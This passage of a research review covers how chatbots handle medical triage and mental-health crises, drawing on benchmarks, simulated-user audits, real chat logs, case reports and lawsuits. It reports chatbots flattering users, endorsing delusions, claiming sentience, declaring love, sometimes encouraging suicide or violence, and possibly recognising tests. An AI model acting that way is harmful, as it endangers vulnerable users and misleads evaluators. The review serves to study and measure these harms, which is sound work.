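| Hua and colleagues, no added instruction | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini Pro and eight others | 6% to 86% of urgent cases | 2% to 27% of other cases, wrongly told to seek urgent care |

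The rows use different cases and definitions, so the models cannot be ranked across them. The last row shows a clear trade-off between missed urgent cases and false alarms. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini Flash Lite missed the fewest urgent cases (5.9%) but gave the most false alarms (26.6% and 20.2%). HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, gave the fewest false alarms but missed 86.3% of urgent cases.

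### Whether newer models do better

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026), the longest comparison, found no overall improvement across 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2. It ran each of 45 real cases through every model ten times. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, but a model that always recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor would have scored 67%, because that was the right advice in 30 of the 45 cases.

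GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them were too cautious. At most 130 of those could have come from cases suited to self-care, so in at least 86 answers it recommended the emergency room for a non-urgent problem. The test included only two emergencies, so it is a poor guide to how often the model underestimates urgency.

More recent results are better, though on different questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On the 50 high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22% (4, 8 and 11 answers). With numbers this small, chance could explain some of the differences.

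The confidence of some of the newest models may also be a better indication of whether they are right. *ELICITED* (2026) examined cases where a model rated a seriously ill patient as low priority. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their errors. A provider could have its chatbot advise the user to call a nurse when the model's confidence is low.

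Models that do better on exam-style questions do not always do better in conversation. In tests by Linzmayer and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model when choosing a level of urgency in a multiple-choice format, at 85.3%, but scored only 71.9% when it answered freely. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in free conversation, at 78.0%. All 12 models underestimated urgency more often in conversation than in the multiple-choice format, although the scoring problem that Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe may explain part of this.

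### False information and deliberate misuse

A chatbot can also repeat a user's false claim, and someone could deliberately set one up to mislead people. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a mild version of the first risk by adding a remark from family or friends that played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed in 13.3% of answers with such a remark, compared with 3.3% without. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

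Deliberate disinformation requires a different test. OpenAI lets customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and an anti-vaccine campaigner could try to build one that presents false claims as medical advice. The triage tests used honest questions and models that nobody had configured to deceive, so their error rates do not measure how easily such a campaigner would succeed. A suitable test would give a model hidden instructions to mislead, ask it common health questions, and count how often it followed them. Testers should repeat this for each way customers can access the model, because a safeguard in the ordinary app may not apply to a customised version.

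### What people gain

The clearest benefit is access. In Pew's survey, 22% of American adults used chatbots for health information because it cost little or nothing, and 18% used them to ask about things they were uncomfortable discussing. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which 27% of those who had used AI for health information in the past month said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit. A chatbot that is right most of the time may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise get no advice. However, the people with the least access are not the main users. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults.

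Chatbots can also prompt people to get care sooner. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study based on patients' diaries, describes a woman who consulted two chatbots. Both stressed that her problem was serious and recommended an immediate ear examination, which she promptly got. One diary cannot show how often this happens, but a fair assessment has to include such cases as well as the missed emergencies.

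Users' satisfaction with chatbot health advice is a poor measure of its accuracy. In Pew's survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful. In the Oxford experiment, people who had used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group but were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

Some comparisons with health professionals are more encouraging. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence* compared triage by nurses and two chatbots with doctors' ratings for about 1,500 emergency patients. ChatGPT 4o matched the doctors' ratings in 76.1% of cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. Chatbot error rates should therefore be compared with human error rates, which can be high. However, this triage took place in a hospital, and a parent at home may give a chatbot a much less complete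 description.

Professionals can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors who assess skin conditions, without warning them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the model when they should not have. If doctors have trouble spotting wrong answers in their own field, patients will probably find it even harder.

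### From one wrong answer to a public health problem

Wrong medical advice existed long before chatbots, and the Oxford control group also chose the wrong option more than half the time. The harm that chatbots add is therefore the difference between the errors people make with them and the errors they would have made anyway:

added errors = number of users × (error rate with a chatbot − error rate without one)

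In the Oxford experiment, people who used chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as people who didn't. If that held for the whole population, chatbots would barely change the number of bad decisions about where to seek care. But they could still change who makes those errors and whether people seek too much care or too little.

People who search the web read different pages, so some worry too much and others too little, and their errors partly cancel out. When millions of people ask the same model, its errors all go in the same direction. The asthma case that described only symptoms may be an example, because ChatGPT Health and all six models in the later test tended to give it less than emergency priority. If the original label is right, people having such an attack would get the same advice from several companies' products, and it wouldn't be urgent enough.

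Over-triage can harm a population too, by filling hospitals with people who do not need them. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 missed 15.7% of urgent cases and wrongly told 18.3% of other people to seek urgent care. If a million people asked about symptoms and 2 in 45 had an emergency, as in Kopka and colleagues' cases, a model with those error rates would miss about 7,000 emergencies and send about 175,000 people to urgent care unnecessarily. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two studies define urgency differently and many people would ignore the advice.

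Vaccines differ because one person's decision affects other people's risk. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak dies out once the share of people who are immune exceeds 1 − 1/R. For measles, R is often estimated at about 15, so the threshold is about 93.3%. Suppose 95% of children have had a vaccine that always works. If a chatbot dissuaded one in fifty of the parents who would otherwise have vaccinated their children, coverage would fall to 93.1%, below the threshold. Measles could then spread among babies too young for the vaccine, whose parents may never have used a chatbot.

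None of the experiments, model tests or surveys described here measured an effect of this kind on a population. The surveys do suggest that chatbots have not replaced doctors. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which about 8 in 10 American adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 from AI. But someone who saw a doctor once that year may still have stayed at home another time when they needed care.

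To measure an effect on the whole population, researchers would have to link chatbot use to health records. When a provider releases a health feature in some regions before others, for example, they could compare changes in emergency visits, late diagnoses and vaccination rates between the regions. The provider would have to share the release dates and regional user numbers. Vaccination would be the hardest outcome to study, because a local news story or a closed clinic could also cause a fall of two percentage points.

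## Tests with simulated users: self-harm, delusions and children

Grading a chatbot's answer to a single question works reasonably well as a test for a rash or a headache, but badly for delusions, because each reply can look harmless while the damage builds up over weeks. Researchers also cannot ethically test chatbots on people in crisis, so they use simulated users, played by a person or a second language model.

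### How a test is built

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical test called SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists first wrote 30 personas by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, permission for something risky, or closeness.

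Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played each persona, instructed to stay in character and try to draw out unsafe replies. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Each of the 30 personas talked to each of the nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude models graded the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, such as reinforcing a false belief or inviting dependence.

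Personas with psychosis and mania drew the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder the fewest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but Claude also played the user and graded the answers, which may have biased the result. The researchers therefore repeated Sonnet 4.5's test with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.9, still below the next-best model's 3.0, although Claude had graded that model.

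To check the grading model, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. The correlation between a clinician and the model was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The model was therefore about as good as a second clinician, but that is not a very high standard here, because the reliability of one clinician's rating was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the usual formula, it would take the average of nine clinicians' ratings to reach 0.8. Random disagreement matters little when a score averages hundreds of replies, but averaging does not remove errors that all the graders share.

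Vague definitions cause some of the disagreement. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), four raters marked whether a chatbot had told the user to end the conversation and seek professional help. Their agreement was barely better than chance. The researchers then asked separately whether the reply recommended professional help and whether it advised the user to cut down on or stop talking to chatbots. On the second question, two coders agreed on about 95% of the replies they both checked.

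### Emergencies described in one message

Chatbots recognise most psychiatric emergencies when the user describes everything plainly. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 cases written by GPT-5.4 and checked by a psychiatrist. The cases covered suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions at four levels of urgency. Each chatbot received one message per case and had to say how soon the person needed an assessment.

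The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 answers to emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The true rate could plausibly be between 1.8% and 15.9%, a wide range because every chatbot received the same 28 emergencies. The other 763 errors all overestimated the urgency, and they made up about six in ten of the answers to non-emergencies. Some of these cases were hard for clinicians too, and two who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

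In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often detected that someone was deteriorating badly but rated the case as less urgent because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. They reported high confidence in all 23 of these answers, so a safeguard triggered by low confidence would have caught none of them.

The typical message was 564 words long and contained every relevant fact. Few people in a crisis write like that, and participants in the Oxford experiment left out important details even when they had the case in front of them. The 5.5% is therefore probably close to a best case for these models.

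### DelusionEval: replaying real conversations

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built *DelusionEval* from real conversations rather than invented users. They started with 391,562 messages from the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, from using chatbots. From 18 of these people's logs, they selected stretches of up to 20 messages that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours. Eight team members checked the selection by hand, which left 589 different conversation histories.

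The tested model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 grades that reply, and the researchers then discard it. For the user's next message, the tested model receives the original chatbot's reply instead of its own. A model's score for a behaviour is the percentage of its replies that show that behaviour.

The 16 behaviours fall into five groups. The sycophancy group includes telling users that their ideas have grand significance. The delusional group includes endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient, and the relationship group includes declaring love and claiming a unique bond. The fourth group is helping with violence or self-harm. The fifth is discouraging violence or self-harm, and it is the only desirable group.

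The researchers tested 16 models. The table gives four of the behaviours for ten of them.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims to be sentient | Shows romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
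| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (low reasoning) | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Original replies in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose histories that contained the behaviour. The last row is a misleading baseline for the same reason. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, it endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of replies. When the worst replies in a log are generated again, the new ones are usually milder. The original chatbots may also have had memory and hidden instructions that the rerun lacked. GPT-4o's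 rerun is the fairer baseline, and Grok 4.20 and two of the Gemini models endorsed delusions more often than that 2024 model did.

Qwen3.5-9B endorsed few delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, so a low score for endorsing delusions does not show that a model is safe. Active help with self-harm was rare in all the models. Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, at 7.0%, and GPT-5.4 gave none.

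Newer or larger models were not reliably better, and letting a model reason for longer made no clear difference. OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and then much better by GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. The larger Qwen model often used its reasoning to classify the conversation as role-play or creative writing that it could continue.

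The published scores rely on a single grader, GPT-5.1, which comes from the same company as the best-scoring model. A Gemini model was about as accurate a grader in earlier checks against human labels. The best-scoring model's lead is probably too large for grader bias to explain, but small differences in the table deserve little weight. All the histories come from 18 people, some of whom contributed far more than others.

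### What changes as a conversation gets longer

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the earlier conversation affects a model's replies. In a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then sent the same test messages to five models, with none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it as context. Human coders scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

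GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with partial history and 2.12 with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even with no history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew. They often took responsibility for the earlier replies attributed to them, so that a change of course would not feel like a betrayal to Lee.

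One message, sent only after the full conversation, expressed suicidal thoughts through metaphor. GPT-4o described what Lee was contemplating as a new beginning. Grok also affirmed it, and did so again in four of five repeat runs. These models missed, or at least did not act on, a danger that the chatbots in the triage test usually caught when the user stated it plainly.

GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history, but Moore and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. When they added 350 earlier messages to the histories, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

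The content of the extra messages may explain this. Lee's conversation escalates throughout, so a longer version contains more evidence that he is ill. Moore and colleagues added messages from before a stretch they had chosen as especially bad, and those earlier messages may have been fairly ordinary. If so, a long conversation can help a model by supplying warning signs, but it can also dilute those signs or draw the model into a pattern.

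Part of that pull comes from the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, as Mehta and colleagues found. But Moore and colleagues still found an effect of conversation length after accounting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviours by about 6. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that claims of sentience and romantic declarations were much more common in longer conversations. The logs can't establish that length causes these messages, because people may keep talking to a chatbot that says it loves them.

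In SIM-VAIL, replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with the manic and psychotic personas. However, the simulated user was trying to make the chatbot fail, so some of this increase reflects mounting pressure from the user rather than the length of the conversation. In a more informative second experiment, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, then let it continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the unaltered version, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later.

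Sterna and colleagues tested when chatbots detect signs of mental illness in a user. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a stressed and isolated man who first reports odd experiences and gradually develops psychotic ideas about technology. The table shows when some of the models first described his experiences in clinical terms, and on how many days they advised him to use chatbots less or stop using them.

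| Model | First clinical description | Days advising him to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never reached that point. As the man got worse, they responded mostly by offering more emotional support. The two GPT-5.1 models identified the problem but kept presenting themselves as his helper.

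It is less clear which row of the table is best. On day 3, the man had reported only mild oddities, and Sterna and colleagues count Claude Haiku 4.5's response as a separate kind of failure, premature medicalisation. Someone told on 28 days out of 30 to stop talking to a chatbot might get help, or might switch to another. Claude Opus 4.5 combined warmth with advice to step back, which seems the most sensible approach, but only a study of real users could show whether it works better.

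Averages over a conversation can hide such differences in timing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app over 20-turn conversations. Both recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so more and more until near the end, when the user was in deeper trouble.

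### From test conditions to real products

Kirgis and colleagues borrowed their set-up from Spiral-Bench, a public test by the independent developer Sam Paech. In Spiral-Bench, the Chinese model Kimi K2 plays a "seeker", a character whom *AI Induced Psychosis* describes as curious and overeager. The seeker eventually rants about delusional beliefs. Each conversation lasts 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades the replies. Like nearly all such tests, Spiral-Bench sends messages to the chatbots through an API, an interface for other software, instead of through the app that people use.

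The difference between the app and the API is large. Research assistants copied messages by hand between Kimi K2 and the ChatGPT app, then ran the same 14 opening situations through the API. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as in the app and recommended help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less, and it behaved somewhat worse in the app, so no standard correction works for API results. The app's hidden instructions and filters might explain the differences, but OpenAI does not publish enough for outsiders to check.

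Results also go out of date, sometimes without any announcement. Spiral-Bench's tests of GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues tested the API model of the same name in early October, using the same openings and the same grader, and found roughly the reverse. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* gives GPT-5 a score above 86 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 a score of 22.4. Rankings like this are best read as records of how the models behaved when they were tested. Retesting is sometimes impossible. When Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tried to fill gaps in their triage data in August 2026, less than five months after the original runs, the two Grok models were no longer available through the service they had used.

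Some tests script the simulated user's messages in advance, so they can grade a chatbot's replies but not the effect of those replies on the user. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, the user starts seeking patterns in turns 4 to 6 and the delusion hardens in turns 7 to 9, however good the chatbot's reply at turn 5 is. Sterna's script has the same limitation.

A simulated user that adapts avoids this but may behave strangely. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still typing to the chatbot. GPT-5 responded encouragingly and did not question any of it. The clinicians in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of its exchanges as at least broadly plausible, which is good, but a plausible message is not evidence that a real patient would have sent it at that moment.

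A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot identified the audit. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and newer models may be better at recognising tests. Replaying real conversations should make a test harder to recognise, but names in DelusionEval's logs were replaced with fictional ones, sometimes including professional titles that look odd in a casual chat. Moore and colleagues warn that this could reveal the test to the model.

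### Researchers posing as teenagers

The best-known test with teenage personas comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), CCDH researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They sent 20 prompts from each account, then ran all 60 prompts 20 more times through the API, which produced 1,200 responses.

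CCDH classed about 636 of the responses (53%) as harmful. Of these, 47% also suggested a follow-up, which in some cases encouraged the supposed child to continue. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised plan, as reported in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. A grader that looked only for warnings would have passed many of these replies.

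The large number of responses makes the 53% look more reliable than it is. Running each prompt 20 times gives a better estimate of how ChatGPT answers that prompt, but there were only 60 prompts. CCDH designed them to probe severe harms, so the figure does not show how often teenagers receive such replies. It also comes from the API, so it may be too high or too low for the app, and an API request does not come from a child's account. The conversations in the three accounts are better evidence of what matters most to a regulator, which is that a user registered as 13 could obtain dangerous advice about self-harm, eating and drugs in one sitting.

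The weight-loss persona also addresses eating disorders, which are not among SIM-VAIL's five vulnerabilities or DelusionEval's 16 behaviours. But twenty prompts to one product provide very little evidence about a danger that the DSA's regulators name explicitly.

In March 2026, CCDH and CNN published a broader test of ten chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland and asked for help with planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the user. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in virtually every exchange, and that the test collected more than 700 responses in total. With roughly 70 responses per chatbot, the gap between the best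 and the worst is far too wide to be due to chance.

ChatGPT has changed since CCDH's first test. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, and in DelusionEval the later GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of replies, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o. However, DelusionEval did not use teenage personas, and it tested the models without the app's age settings. Testers could easily check whether the app has become safer for teenagers by sending the same 60 prompts in the app from accounts registered to 13-year-olds after every major release, and publishing the share of harmful replies each time.

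## Documented cases: chat logs, patient records and lawsuits

Tests with simulated users cannot show how months of such conversations affect a real person's health. Chat logs, psychiatric records and court files contain evidence about real people, but nearly all of these are cases in which something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such problems are among users.

Some of these people died by suicide, which rarely has a single cause. In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 at any hour, and several European countries run an emotional support line on 116 123.

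### Nineteen chat logs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had reported it. Some volunteered through an online survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel AI has harmed them, and journalists referred a few. All the logs analysed show signs of delusions because the researchers excluded those that did not. Two people account for almost half the messages.

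The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot does in a message. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score, from 0 to 10, how well each code fitted every message, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but codes about self-harm and violence needed a 9. To check the model, human raters judged 20 messages per code without seeing its output.

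| Behaviour | Share of messages | Model's labels that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
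| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the two heaviest users do not dominate them. Agreement between the model and the majority of human raters was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 among the humans themselves. But the model's mistakes were mostly to apply a code where the human majority did not. Among 280 randomly chosen messages, it applied the code in question 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. The figure for sentience claims looks reliable, but the one for grand significance could be far too high.

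Sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's text, or more than 70% according to a chart caption. The category includes ordinary encouragement and restating what the user said, which a good therapist also does, so the figure is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The study had no comparison group of untroubled users, whose chatbots may well have praised them almost as often.

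The individual cases in the logs are more informative than the percentages. One person started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's personas. After a faulty explanation of physics, a third became convinced that they had invented a way to see the future, and the chatbot flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies. One user presented contrary evidence from articles and acquaintances, but the chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. The belief-feedback loop continued in this case even though the user had brought in outside sources that should have broken it.

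After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. Like the earlier link with longer conversations, this is only a correlation.

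### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. The table shows how the chatbots responded within the next three messages. A chatbot could respond in more than one way, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
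|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% (about 47) | 59.6% (about 50) |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% (about 40) | 16.7% (about 14) |
| Encouraged or assisted the harm | 9.9% (about 7) | 33.3% (about 28) |

(The counts are slightly higher than the percentages imply because the researchers' statistical method pulls each percentage a little towards that response's overall rate. One passage in the paper puts encouragement of violence at 17%, which is probably a slip, since that is the figure for discouragement.)

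The study's most alarming finding, that chatbots encouraged violence a third of the time, is also one of its least secure. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but not all of the replies. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only 3 of 10 labels for assisting violence and 3 of 10 for assisting self-harm. If the same rates applied here, about 8 of the 28 replies labeled as encouraging violence and 2 of the 7 labeled as encouraging self-harm would be correctly labeled. The true numbers could be higher, because a reply to an explicit threat is harder to misread than a message picked from anywhere in a log. Raters also confirmed only 3 of 10 labels for discouraging violence, so replies that did so may also have been rarer than the table shows.

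In one clear case of chatbot failure, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

Only three of the 19 participants sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones. One participant died by suicide. The log records what the chatbot wrote to that person, but readers cannot tell from it whether a better reply would have prevented the death.

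DelusionEval uses conversations from the same logs, and Mehta and colleagues' study of who influences whom appears to draw on them too. The three papers address different questions, but they should not count as three independent samples of people.

### Reports from users and families

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, by Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), covers more cases in less depth. They analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest. Two clinicians coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

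Delusions were judged to be clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). Fifty of those 102 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones (58 reports against 35), which would be consistent with chatbots flattering users. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, 56.8% described social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four relatives or other people reported a death by suicide. Thirteen of the affected people were under 18.

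The 49% figure for validation probably reflects the design of the form as much as the chatbots' behavior. People wrote short accounts from memory, so validation may have occurred even where a report does not mention it. The form for relatives asked what type of harm had been "caused" and offered a checklist that included psychosis, divorce and job loss. Nobody verified the answers or any diagnosis.

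The form also makes it hard to tell how many of these people were previously well. Among those who wrote about themselves, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The figure was 8.9% among those described by others, but the form had no question for relatives about earlier diagnoses, so it includes only cases where they volunteered the information. The clinicians suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9% of reports, but their agreement on this was poor (0.35).

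In the 86 reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats. If sycophancy and memory strengthen delusions, cases should have risen in this period. But the form opened in August 2025, when recent events were freshest in memory and the press was covering many such stories, and ChatGPT use was growing quickly throughout. These factors could also explain the dates. Morrin and colleagues treat their results as an early safety signal, which seems reasonable.

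### Psychiatric notes and single patients

Patient records avoid one of these problems, because the clinicians who wrote them were not collecting complaints about AI. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for 22 terms, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT" (PsyPost, *AI and mental health*). The terms appeared in 181 of more than ten million notes, concerning 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed that 38 patients showed possible harm from chatbot use. The most common problem was worsened delusions, which affected 11 of the 38.

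Thirty-eight patients out of 53,974 is about one in 1,400, but this is not the rate of harm among psychiatric patients, because a case could be counted only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Most patients in the psychology students' survey described earlier had not told their therapist about their chatbot use, so the undercount could be large. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. Østergaard also expects that part of the rise over time reflects staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers stress that the notes do not establish a direct causal link.

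*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025), a case report, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs contained replies that validated and encouraged the belief, including the one quoted in the paper's title. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later and she went back to hospital briefly.

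Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction often stop it, see whether the reaction fades, and watch whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again. This case resembles such a test, but too many things changed at once to isolate the chatbot's effect. The first episode came after a period of little sleep, while she was taking prescribed stimulants, which can themselves trigger psychosis. Before the second, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. The case makes it plausible that a chatbot can help shape a first psychosis, but it cannot show whether she would have become ill without one.

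In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of their patient's illness, but thought it was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline. That may turn out to be the usual pattern. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis, and that the existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

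### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

Lawsuits have produced the most detailed public accounts, but these are also the easiest to misread. A complaint gives one side's version of events and is written to win the case. A judge who allows a case to proceed at an early stage normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would amount to a valid claim. A settlement ends the dispute without a court deciding what happened.

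| Person | Defendant | Central allegation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI, its founders and Google | A defective companion chatbot contributed to his death | Agreement in principle to settle in January 2026; no finding on cause |
| Adam Raine, 16 | OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged and assisted his suicide | Coordinated with similar cases in February 2026; before trial in July 2026 |
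| Zane Shamblin, Joe Ceccanti, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking | OpenAI | ChatGPT caused delusions, suicidal thoughts and death | As above |
| Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin | OpenAI | ChatGPT caused delusions and, for Madden and Irwin, suicidal thoughts | As above |

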